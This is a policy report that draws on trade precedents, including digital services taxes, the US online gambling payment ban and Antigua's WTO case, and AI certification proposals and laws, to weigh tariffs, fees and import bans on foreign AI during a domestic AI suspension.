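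Meanwhile, 23 WTO members have promised since May 8 not to charge each other such duties. A group of 67, which may overlap with the first, is putting into effect an agreement on electronic commerce that permanently bans the duties among its parties, but it has not managed to make the agreement part of WTO law. The United States even objected when the WTO's director-general agreed to act as the agreement's official depositary, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

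Countries that are outside these groups and have made no similar promise in a trade deal are now free to charge duties on digital imports. Jose expects few to do so soon, because the moratorium was probably never the main obstacle. No member charged such duties when it lapsed in 1999 and 2003, and the practical problems of collecting them remain.

### Raising money and changing behaviour

The British and French taxes are meant to raise money. Britain wants large digital companies to contribute more to its public finances and isn't trying to discourage its citizens from using search engines. It chose a low rate partly to limit the effect on prices, and it taxes low-margin services less so that the tax doesn't make them uneconomic. Such a tax raises more as use of the services grows, whereas a charge designed to stop people using them would be failing if use grew and would raise nothing if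 use stopped.

Between 2019 and 2024, the share of British internet users on social media rose from 88% to 96%, and the share using online marketplaces rose from 81% to 90%. The government takes this as a sign that the tax has had little effect on the wider market but admits that the evidence isn't conclusive. The pandemic also pushed people online in those years. If customers bought 1% less for each 1% rise in price, a 2% tax passed on in full would reduce sales by about 2%. That drop would not be visible in the totals for a market such as British digital advertising, which grew by 41% in 2021 alone. The figures therefore can't show how customers would respond to a charge of 50% or 100%, which is closer to what a government would need to keep them from switching to foreign AI.

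Some developing countries want to use customs duties on digital products to change customers' behaviour. They hope that making imports more expensive would give their own software and media companies time to grow before they have to compete fully with Google or Netflix. Many also want the revenue, but the two aims partly conflict because customers who switch to local products stop paying the duty. Critics answer that the duties would raise costs for every business that relies on foreign software, and that only countries with large markets could support protected companies. No country has charged such a duty, so neither side can cite an actual example.

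The tariffs that the United States threatened were also meant to change behaviour, in this case the behaviour of governments. The United States got Canada to drop its tax without collecting any revenue from a tariff imposed for that purpose. Any country that charged American AI companies enough to turn customers away would have to take the same threat into account.

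## The United States ban on foreign online gambling

A digital services tax leaves foreign companies free to serve local users. In October 2006 the United States went further and tried to cut its residents off from foreign gambling sites. Many of these sites operated from small countries such as Antigua and Barbuda, where American police could not arrest their owners or seize their servers. Congress therefore targeted payments to the sites, because most customers paid through banks and card companies that had to obey American law.

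### How the 2006 Act works

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, set out in the United States Code's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2015), applies to online bets that already break a federal or state law in the place where someone makes or receives them. A gambling business that knowingly accepts credit, card payments, bank transfers or cheques for such bets commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Banks, card networks and money-transfer companies must have procedures "reasonably designed" to identify and block the payments. These rules don't punish the person who places the bet.

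When a customer in Ohio tries to pay $100 into an account with a poker site in Antigua, the card network asks the customer's bank to approve the payment and includes a code for the type of merchant. If the code is for gambling and the merchant is abroad, the bank can refuse without knowing anything else about the site. Prosecutors can deal with a domestic operator directly. According to Stop Predatory Gambling's *UIGEA 2006 Fact Sheet* (2012), a guide hosted by an anti-gambling campaign, the main point of the financial rules is to act against offshore operators that the law can't otherwise reach.

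The regulations are supposed to let lawful bets through, but banks have little reason to avoid blocking them. They aren't liable for blocking a payment that they reasonably believed to be illegal, and they comply with the Act if they follow their card network's approved procedures.

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve, which wrote the regulations, considered a list of illegal operators for banks to check. They rejected it as impractical and ineffective, and instead told payment firms to look into what their business customers do. Banks did not have to comply until June 2010.

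The Act makes only minor use of website blocking. A court can order an internet company to remove a gambling site, or a link to one, from a server that the company controls. The order must give the exact location of the site or link, and the company has no duty to look for others. Such an order cannot remove a site on a server in Antigua.

### The companies that left and the companies that stayed

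Online poker grew quickly before the Act. The consultancy Christiansen Capital Advisors estimated that the industry's revenues rose from $82.7 million in 2001 to $2.4 billion in 2005. The largest site, PartyPoker, had as many as 80,000 players logged in at once. Its owner, PartyGaming, was based in Gibraltar, was listed on the London Stock Exchange and earned most of its revenue from Americans.

When Congress passed the Act, PartyGaming's shares lost more than half their value in a day. The company closed its real-money games to Americans within two weeks. In 2009 it agreed to pay $105 million to settle with American prosecutors over its earlier business.

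Fear of prosecution explains PartyGaming's exit better than blocked cards do, because the company left more than three years before banks had to comply with the payment rules. A listed company has public accounts, well-known directors and shareholders who may not want to own a business that the United States considers criminal.

PokerStars, a private company based on the Isle of Man, stayed in the American market. The Act covers games "subject to chance", and PokerStars argued that poker is a game of skill. The company overtook PartyPoker and came to control more than two-thirds of the online poker market. That share is worldwide, so we can't tell from it how many American players moved to PokerStars and how many stopped playing. But some business clearly passed from a foreign company that obeyed the ban to foreign companies that didn't.

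These companies still had to move money in and out of the United States. In June 2009 prosecutors ordered four banks to freeze more than $34 million that poker sites owed to about 27,000 players, or roughly $1,260 each. Gambling is unusually vulnerable to this kind of enforcement because it needs payments in both directions, and players who doubt they will be paid their winnings have little reason to deposit money.

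On April 15, 2011, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker and several associates. They alleged that the defendants had disguised deposits as payments to fake online shops for goods such as jewellery and golf balls. A false merchant code gets a payment past the bank's check, but it also deceives the bank, and bank fraud can bring 30 years in prison rather than five. Prosecutors also seized the companies' web addresses and sought $3 billion in a civil case. PokerStars and Full Tilt immediately stopped offering real-money games to Americans. In 2012 PokerStars settled for $731 million without admitting wrongdoing.

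The payment rules alone therefore did not drive out the largest sites. They made it expensive to serve Americans and led the companies to hide what they were doing, which strengthened the prosecutors' case. Even then, those sites kept serving Americans for four and a half years after the Act became law.

Other offshore sites remain. In 2024 Michigan's gambling regulator ordered one of the best known, Bovada, to stop serving the state. Many such sites accept cryptocurrency, which customers can send without asking a bank to approve a payment to a casino. The American Gaming Association estimated in 2022 that Americans bet about $64 billion a year with illegal bookmakers and offshore sites. The association represents licensed casinos, which would gain from a crackdown, and its figure includes bets placed with bookmakers inside the United States.

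Several states have since legalised online gambling, and PartyPoker now runs separate networks for players in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Michigan. Legal sites have presumably drawn some customers away from offshore ones, so the size of the offshore market today is a poor measure of how well the payment rules worked.

### Antigua's case at the WTO

Antigua and Barbuda had complained to the WTO in March 2003, before the Act existed. It challenged three older federal laws, including the Wire Act, which together prohibited gambling companies from taking remote bets across borders.

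The dispute fell under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in which each country lists the services it opens to foreign suppliers. The American list included "other recreational services (except sporting)". The United States denied that this covered gambling, but both the panel that first heard the case and the Appellate Body held that it did.

A country that has opened a service without reservations may not limit the number of suppliers through quotas. The United States argued that its laws contained no quotas because they mentioned no numbers. In its April 2005 report, the WTO's Appellate Body replied that zero is a quantity, so a total ban amounts to a quota of zero. The panel had pointed out that a country could otherwise prohibit all foreign services by leaving numbers out of the law.

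A ban can break this rule even if it treats domestic and foreign companies the same way. *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (Irwin and Weiler, 2008) describes this part of the controversial ruling as especially important, because the Appellate Body treated what looked like an internal regulation as a limit on market access. A government may therefore need an exception to justify a ban that it sees as ordinary consumer protection.

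GATS has an exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". The panel had rejected this defence because the United States refused to consult Antigua about less restrictive solutions. The Appellate Body disagreed and accepted that the three laws were necessary. It also agreed that remote gambling raises distinct concerns, so the United States could treat it differently from casino gambling.

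A country using the exception must also avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries. The United States said it did not discriminate, because its laws prohibited remote betting by any company. Antigua pointed to the Interstate Horseracing Act, which appears to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or online between states where such bets are legal. The United States answered that this civil law could not override its criminal laws, but did not convince the panel or the Appellate Body.

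The Appellate Body did not decide whether American companies were allowed to take such bets. The United States had to prove that the ban applied equally to them, and it lost only on this point. USTR later described the problem as "one narrow aspect involving horse racing".

Antigua had also named four American betting companies that it said the US government had failed to prosecute. The Appellate Body gave this little weight and looked mainly at the wording of the laws, because a few cases prove nothing without evidence of the wider pattern of enforcement. An exemption written into a law is therefore much easier to challenge than uneven enforcement.

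A government can best defend a ban on foreign providers when its own providers are under the same ban. If it exempts some of them, it has to show that the exemption doesn't favour domestic companies. An AI suspension has this defence at the start, because it stops domestic providers by definition. But an exemption for, say, a domestic company's older models could cause the same trouble as the horse-racing exemption if foreign companies with similar models did not qualify.

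### An award of $21 million a year

The United States had until April 3, 2006, to comply, either by opening remote betting on horse races to foreign companies or by prohibiting it for American ones. Six months after the deadline, Congress passed the gambling payments Act with a provision that it would not change which horse-racing bets were legal. In March 2007 a WTO panel found that the United States had failed to comply, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*.

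Antigua then asked for permission to retaliate. The amount of retaliation allowed depended on how much Antiguan companies would have earned if the United States had complied, so the two sides disagreed about what compliance would have meant. The table gives Antigua's claim and the award from the WTO's *United States* (2007), and the American estimate from USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007).

| | What the United States would have opened to Antigua | Antigua's lost exports per year |
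|---|---|---|
| Antigua | All remote gambling | $3,443 million |
| United States | Remote betting on horse races | At most $0.5 million |
| Arbitrator | Remote betting on horse races | $21 million |

The United States pointed out that Antigua was claiming nearly four times its gross domestic product. The arbitrator accepted the United States' narrower view of what compliance required but calculated Antigua's losses differently. The award was 42 times the United States' estimate of those losses and less than 1% of Antigua's claim. The United States "must be pretty happy with that amount", according to a comment in *The Gambling Arbitration* (2007).

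The award let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year, but did not require the United States to pay anything. Antigua could, for example, allow local companies to sell American films without paying the studios. The arbitrator accepted that blocking American services, the usual form of retaliation, was not practicable or effective for Antigua.

The dispute is still unresolved. In 2016, Antigua's side claimed that the United States had collected more than $1 billion in fines and seizures from gambling operators in Antigua (Jamaica Observer, 2016). *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the United States was still refusing to pay Antigua in August 2026. At $21 million a year, the award adds up to about $400 million over the 19 years since it was made, which is a large sum for Antigua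 but gives the United States little reason to change its laws.

### How the services rules apply to AI

Governments drew up their original GATS commitments in the early 1990s, and none of them mentions AI, but the agreement can still cover it. In a dispute over films and music, the Appellate Body held that China's commitments covered electronic distribution, whether or not it had been technically feasible when China made them. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that a government's AI policy falls under GATS if it affects trade in services. But she finds some uncertainty about how the old rules apply, partly because AI services are hard to classify.

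At least 77 countries have made commitments on data processing, but these may not cover every AI model, because WTO members generally classify a service by what it provides rather than by the technology behind it. For example, an app that diagnoses skin cancer is probably a medical service, even though it works by processing data. A country that has made commitments on data processing but not on medical services could probably keep the app out.

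General-purpose models are harder to assign to a single service sector because the same model can write software, translate contracts and tutor children. A ban on such a model might affect several trade commitments, including some in sectors the government never meant to restrict. If a country has opened medical diagnosis to foreign companies, it may be unable to require them to use domestic AI, since that would take back part of what it promised.

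Where a commitment applies, a ban on foreign AI would probably count as a quota of zero, so the government would need an exception. The public order exception requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Another GATS exception covers measures necessary to protect human life or health, and it might apply to a suspension meant to prevent deadly accidents or attacks.

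Under either exception, opponents could argue that a milder measure would work. If a government banned automated insurance decisions, for instance, they could cite Germany, which allows them but requires insurers to offer human review of refusals. A government that suspended AI would have to explain why testing or licensing could not reduce the danger enough.

GATS also has a security exception, which lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The exception applies only in certain circumstances, including services for the military and a "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine over a similar exception for trade in goods, a WTO panel held that panels may check whether such an emergency exists. The United States maintains that each country can decide this for itself.

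On the panel's reading, the exception would be more useful to a government that feared a hostile state's use of AI than to one that feared accidents with commercial products. The emergency is easier to show if countries are already close to conflict over AI. A suspension meant to protect the public from both domestic and foreign systems fits better under the exceptions for public order and health.

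The WTO's Appellate Body still has no members, so a government that lost such a case today could usually leave it unresolved by appealing, as could the loser of the CBAM dispute. The United States has blocked the selection of new members for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. After such an appeal, a trading partner that wanted to retaliate would have to do so without the WTO's permission.

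## Proposals and laws that shut out AI from countries without equivalent rules

The American gambling ban applied to foreign sites no matter how strictly their own governments regulated them. A country that restricts AI could instead admit AI, and goods made with it, only from countries with similar rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail how such a system could work internationally. Nobody has built one, but the EU and the United States have laws and bills that resemble parts of it.

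### The certification proposal

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify the countries that enforce them. It would not certify companies or individual models. The proposal leaves out military AI, because arms control is slow and often fails.

To qualify, a country would need laws that meet the standards and a regulator able to enforce them. In the version that the paper sketches, the country would have to license three things:

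- training and releasing any model that takes more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 operations
- companies that train large models, which would have to show that they keep them secure
- data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers

National regulators would inspect the companies, because international inspectors might learn the leading laboratories' methods and pass them on. A country without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to inspect companies on its behalf.

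Members would enforce the standards through trade. They would refuse AI products whose supply chains include an uncertified country, and any AI used to develop a product would have to have been trained in a certified country. They could also stop exporting advanced chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries.

In the basic form of the proposal, each government decides whether to write these bans into law. Some would probably choose not to, since a ban hurts a country's own importers and other members might do the enforcing. In the strong form, the bans are a condition of certification, so a government that stopped enforcing them would lose its certificate and its access to the other members' markets. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually requires governments to act together, but here it would happen unless they agreed to prevent it.

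Fewer governments would join the strong form, and it would depend heavily on the largest markets. Trager and colleagues warn that if one of those markets left, the others might revert to the basic form or the system might collapse.

### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The proposal borrows from three existing systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. The agency can't punish anyone, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the agency's standards. China and the EU have related policies. The International Maritime Organization similarly audits governments' shipping rules, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fail. The Financial Action Task Force assesses countries' controls on money laundering and publishes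 "black" and "grey" lists of countries with weak controls.

Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. They also report that the share of countries complying with the Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither figure isolates the effect of the audits. Aircraft also became far more reliable after 1944, and a country can adopt the recommended rules without reducing money laundering, which they acknowledge is hard to assess.

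These systems also have an advantage over controls on AI, because an aircraft carries a registration, a ship flies a flag, and both arrive at a place where an official can turn them away.

### Why a country would join

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the longer report, Trager, Kreps and Harack write that the system could begin with a few major economies. Those economies' import bans would then give other countries a reason to join.

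A country has a stronger reason to join when more of its exports go to members. Suppose a country earns an extra $6 billion a year by leaving AI unregulated. It exports $50 billion of affected goods a year, on which its companies make a 20% profit, or $10 billion. If members buy 80% of these goods, an import ban would cost the country $8 billion a year, so it gains by joining. If they buy 40%, the ban would cost $4 billion, so it gains by staying out. Joining pays only if members buy more than 60% of the goods.

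The real threshold would be higher if exporters could find other customers, as Turkish manufacturers seem to have done after the EU announced CBAM. A ban on chip exports to the country would lower the threshold, because the country would lose computing power as well as sales. Chips are also easier to control than software because people can't copy them.

Trager and colleagues had in mind minimum standards that many governments could accept. If the members had instead suspended a class of AI, a country that joined them would have to suspend it too. It would give up far more than if it only had to license developers, so the members would need to account for a much larger share of its trade to persuade it to join.

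### A car designed with an uncertified model

Suppose a carmaker in a certified country uses a model from an uncertified one to design a battery casing. An engineer tells the model how strong and light the casing must be, picks one of its suggestions, alters it and tests it. A factory presses the casing from ordinary aluminium, and the finished car arrives at a port in another member country.

A customs inspector can weigh the car and read its papers, and a laboratory can crash-test it. If the car uses AI while driving, a specialist could examine its computer and perhaps identify the model. But no one can tell from the casing whether its shape came from a person, a certified model or an uncertified model, since any of them could have produced it.

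The inspector would have to rely on records. Invoices and logs would show whether the carmaker bought access from a foreign provider, but there may be no record outside the company if the engineer ran an open-weight model on an office computer. The casing might also come from a supplier that bought the design from someone else. Members would also have to decide how much use of AI should keep a product out, since few would turn away a car because a translator had used an uncertified model for the manual.

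Trager and colleagues point to "chain-of-custody" audits for goods that look the same whether or not they meet a standard. These audits track a product through every company that handles it. The Forest Stewardship Council uses them for timber. An auditor can compare how much certified wood a sawmill bought with how much it sold, so any uncertified wood sold as certified shows up as a surplus. The method doesn't work for designs, because a company can copy a design any number of times. The paper also mentions techniques for marking the origin of digital files. Such a mark could identify the drawing of the casing, but it would not carry over to the metal casing made from it.

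If countries are certified, the inspector only has to establish which countries the car and its parts came from, which is easier than tracing designs. The carmaker's own government is responsible for keeping its engineers away from uncertified models. It can search offices, question staff and punish false statements, none of which a foreign customs officer can do. Certification therefore gives the job of detection to a better-equipped authority, but that authority still has to find out which model the engineer used.

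If the car comes from an uncertified country, members could presume that uncertified AI helped to design it. CBAM similarly applies default values to steel without verified emissions data, but a default value only raises the charge, whereas this presumption would keep the car out. As more manufacturers use AI in design, such a rule would come close to banning all manufactured goods from uncertified countries. Members could limit the rule to products such as chatbots and robots, but uncertified countries would then keep most of their exports and have less reason to join.

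Certification also distinguishes less between individual companies than CBAM does. A Turkish mill that cuts its emissions saves its customers money whatever the Turkish government does. Under certification, a careful AI developer in an uncertified country would still be shut out, while a careless one in a certified country could keep selling until its regulator caught it. The American aviation checks have the same weakness because they assess a government's oversight, not each airline. Regulators may accept this weakness for AI because, unlike the carbon in steel, the danger from a model used to design a product has no agreed unit and leaves nothing in the product to measure.

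### The EU's AI Act

Among laws already in force, the EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to the proposal, but it applies EU rules directly to foreign companies, regardless of the rules in their home countries. It covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies that provide or use an AI system whose output is used in the EU.

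The EU AI Act can apply to a company that never sells its AI system in Europe. For example, it can cover a company in Singapore that scores a German bank's loan applications with AI and sends back the results. Lawmakers included this rule to stop companies from avoiding the Act by outsourcing.

The rule probably doesn't cover the battery casing, because the Act's examples of output are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The model's drawing would count as output, but if a factory outside the EU uses the drawing, only the car enters the EU.

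Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and require the provider to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have used its power to restrict a model.

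A Chinese model that met the Act's requirements could stay on the market even if China had no equivalent law. In this respect the Act is more like CBAM than like certification. The Act excludes systems intended solely for military, defence or national security purposes, a gap the certification proposal shares. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exclusions in many other countries.

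### Bans on government use

The American measures aimed most directly at Chinese AI apply to government computers. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reports that the order became public in October, lets agencies request exceptions and does not cover national security systems. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). South Korea restricted DeepSeek on its government computers in February 2025.

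The American order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which raises the same difficulty as the battery casing. A contractor might adapt a DeepSeek model, rename it and build it into an accounting program. But a government agency can require its suppliers to disclose the models they use, and it can cancel the contract of any supplier that lies, so such a rule is easier to enforce than a ban on imports.

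A bipartisan bill would keep all Chinese AI, not just DeepSeek, out of federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. It would not restrict private use.

### Rules and proposals that apply to everyone

In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban. His bill would prohibit AI technology imports from China and exports to it, joint research, and American investment in Chinese AI, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. TechInformed (2025) reports that it would stop Americans from downloading models such as DeepSeek R1. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million, and companies fines of $100 million. The bill would exclude Chinese AI however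 strictly China regulated it. By July 2026 it had no co-sponsors and had not advanced since its introduction, according to AIP's bill tracker, *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*.

In July 2026 Trump administration officials were also discussing how to discourage American companies from using Chinese models through measures short of a ban: regulatory pressure, procurement limits and security warnings (ChinaTechNews, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). The Commerce Department had earlier considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which mainly restricts what companies may supply to listed organisations. By October the department had listed no developers of Chinese open-weight models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

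The United States already shuts out some foreign goods that may contain AI. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that it considers a security risk. In December 2025 it added foreign-made drones, which effectively barred companies from importing, marketing or selling them, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July 2026 it added foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices (FCC 2026).

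These listings depend on where a product is made, so officials don't have to identify any AI inside it. That makes them a poor match for a rule about AI, since the listing covers a German robot running an American model but not an American-made robot running a Chinese model.

The Commerce Department tightened its chip export controls in November 2026. The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Data centres abroad that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil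 face extra licensing requirements because buyers might pass the chips on.

This resembles the export half of the certification proposal, including its duties for data centres. But the extra licensing depends on the risk of smuggling, so Malaysia could not avoid it just by adopting strict AI safety laws.

### The data-centre moratorium

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would make trade depend on another country's rules. It would also stop the construction and expansion of data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation (Office of Representative Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The sponsors want to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Senator Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

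The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware, including AI chips, to any country without similar protections, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders). China is one such country. The ban would address development leakage by making it harder for foreign companies to build the data centres that Americans could not. It would not stop American customers from using AI that already runs abroad, but they would not immediately need a foreign substitute because existing American data centres would keep operating.

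WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass either chamber.

The table compares these measures with the AI Act.

| Measure | Status | Who must comply | What the restriction depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties phased in | Providers and users of AI, including some abroad | Whether the company meets EU rules |
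| DeepSeek order | In force | US civilian agencies | Which company developed the AI |
| Covered List entries | In force | Anyone selling the goods in the US | Where the product was made |
| Remote-access rule | In force | Chip sellers and data centres abroad | The customer's country and the risk of diversion |
| Hawley bill | Proposed | Everyone in the US | Whether the AI comes from China |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Proposed | Data-centre builders and hardware exporters | Whether the buyer's country has similar protections |

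### Objections and replies

Critics fear that such rules would split the world into separate AI markets. In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) argue that cutting ties with China could stifle American innovation and weaken the technical lead the bill is meant to protect. Trager and colleagues argue that regulation will fragment anyway if each country writes its own rules, whereas certified countries would share one standard and trade freely with each other.

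This reply works only if the main AI powers join the same system. The paper accepts that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have partly conflicting interests in AI. It suggests that a group of allied countries could start alone, which would be faster but make the standards less legitimate elsewhere. If the United States and China each led such a group, smaller countries might have to choose one market and lose access to the other.

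Another objection is that governments would use safety as an excuse to protect their own companies. China's commerce ministry called the DeepSeek order discriminatory and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Unlike a ban on a named company or country, an international standard would partly answer this complaint, because any country could qualify by meeting it. But the members would still decide who qualifies, and they would have an interest in keeping out competitors.

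Trager and colleagues believe that the import bans they propose could be lawful under the WTO's exceptions. As in the gambling case, a government would probably have to show that its ban was necessary. That is easier for a dangerous chatbot than for the car, because refusing a car that passes every crash test does little to protect the buyer. For the car, the government would have to argue that the ban makes dangerous AI development abroad less profitable, and nobody has tested whether it would.

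A ban on open-weight models would be hard to enforce in practice because it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so inspecting large data centres would miss many users. To enforce the Hawley bill, the police would have to find files on private computers.

Supporters of a ban can answer that large companies would mostly obey it. Cloud providers would stop hosting the banned models, and businesses would hesitate to build products on them. Copies already downloaded would fall behind as foreign developers released better models. But a ban would have to keep out those new models as well, and one person who downloads a model abroad can share it with everyone else.

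## Tariffs, fees and bans on foreign AI: what the cases imply

A government that suspends a class of AI systems could put a tariff on foreign substitutes, charge foreign providers a fee for market access, ban the substitutes, or refuse imported goods that contain foreign AI or were designed with its help. No government has tried any of these during an AI suspension, so the evidence has to come from related cases.

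| Case | What moves | How fast | What officials can observe | Who is liable | Evasion | Partners' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU carbon charge | Orders for steel and other materials, later the plants | Months for orders, years for plants | Weight and origin at customs, emissions through a verifier | The EU importer | Sending the cleanest output to Europe (expected) | A WTO case from Russia, but also new carbon prices |
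| California's charge on imported power | Electricity generation | Within the hour | The amount of power, but not its source | The importer | Swapping contracts, hiding the source | Neighbouring utilities can profit from the swaps |
| Digital services taxes | Very little | No visible shift | Revenue that companies report | The company, foreign or domestic | None found in Britain | American tariff threats, to which Canada gave in |
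| US gambling ban | Bets, to sites that ignored the ban | The largest site left within two weeks | Card payments | The site, while banks must block payments | False merchant codes, later cryptocurrency | Antigua won at the WTO but gained little |
| Fable 5 suspension | Requests to AI models | Hours or days | No border measure to enforce | Anthropic | None needed, as other models stayed on sale | Talk of building national models |

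A tariff, fee or ban on foreign AI would be harder to enforce than Britain's tax on a few large companies that report their own revenue. Officials would often be unable to trace a service to its source, as with California's imported power, and some providers would hide, as the gambling sites did.

### What moves quickly and what moves slowly

AI use can move to a new supplier quickly, and in this it resembles electricity far more than steel. A steel buyer who wants a new supplier has to agree on quality and wait for a ship, while a developer can change AI models by editing one line of code. GLM's traffic on OpenRouter grew twelvefold in two days in June 2026. *State of AI* found a similar shift over a longer period, with Chinese open-weight models rising from as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

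AI models are less interchangeable than megawatt-hours, though. Lisk (2026), in the student thesis *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, estimated that when one product's price rises by 1%, use of a typical product in the same group (open-weight or proprietary) rises by about 0.13%, and use of a typical product in the other group rises by less than 0.01%. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its traffic almost entirely from the previous Claude model. They also found that most firms using several models on Microsoft's cloud service still sent more than 90% of their requests to one of them.

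These habits would slow leakage if a suspension left similar domestic models on sale. But suspending a whole class of models would remove the substitute customers normally pick first. Neither study covers this case, because customers in both could keep using the kind of model they preferred.

Computing capacity moves more like heavy industry. Huawei began clearing land for its Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia in October 2023, and the first building with AI chips was running by June 2025, according to *Huawei Horinger* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites by satellite. Epoch AI estimates that the site has cost $6.4 billion so far. Buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation.

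Leakage of AI use could begin quickly and then slow down. Customers could fill the spare capacity of foreign data centres within days, much as grid operators turned to idle gas plants in Pennsylvania. Further leakage would require foreign companies to build more data centres, make their models more efficient or take capacity from other customers.

### The premises behind a border measure

The argument for a border measure depends on five claims:

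- The leakage passes through the home market.
- Officials can identify foreign AI there.
- The government can hold someone liable.
- The charge can match the burden on domestic providers.
- Trading partners will not undo the measure.

Leakage passes through the home market when home customers buy from a foreign provider. But *State of AI* reports that more than half of OpenRouter's use comes from outside the United States. If the American government suspended American companies' models everywhere, a business in Brazil would lose them too and might switch to a Chinese model.

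Suppose the suspended companies had earned $60 billion a year at home and $40 billion abroad. An import ban could stop foreign rivals from taking the $60 billion. But if those rivals took half of the foreign business, they would gain $20 billion a year, some of which they could spend on better models. CBAM has the same gap, because it applies only to imports into the EU and so doesn't protect a European steelmaker from losing an order in Cairo to a foreign rival.

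Foreign AI bought for domestic use may not look like an import. OpenRouter assigns customers to countries by billing address in its data, but one corporate account can cover staff in several countries. A bank could buy foreign AI through its Singapore branch and let employees in New York use it.

### Finding foreign AI and someone to charge

A hosted service, which runs on the provider's computers, is the easiest kind of foreign AI to find because the provider has a name, a price list and a way to collect money. It is harder to find when a domestic software company sends its customers' requests to a foreign model without disclosing it. Card networks can identify gambling payments by their code, but an invoice for accounting software doesn't show which model processes the receipts.

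Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax" on AI, charged where people use it, wherever the model runs. An AI company would pay a percentage of what it bills local users. The cloud company that runs the model would check the number of tokens and tell the government how much tax is due. If it couldn't verify the count, it would apply a standard charge based on typical use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generates its answers.

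The standard charge resembles CBAM's default values and would have similar uses. But a steelmaker can't hide most of a blast furnace's output, while an AI company can under-report the tokens a model produces while reasoning or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet solved the first two stages of their audit. The scheme also relies on the cloud company for evidence. If both the model and the cloud company are abroad, the home government may have no power over either.

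Use of downloaded open-weight models is even harder to observe, but the suspension itself can still reach some of it. If the order covers every provider in the country, a domestic cloud company selling access to a Chinese open-weight model has to stop, even though nothing crosses the border. Covering every provider matters because Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies hosting models in late 2025, up from 27 early that year, and sometimes more than 20 of them offered the same model.

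Some organisations would still run their own copies of AI models. Irwin and colleagues suggest research on an international register of advanced chips and on monitoring built into the hardware. A register might reveal a bank with thousands of AI chips, but not a programmer running a small model on a desktop computer.

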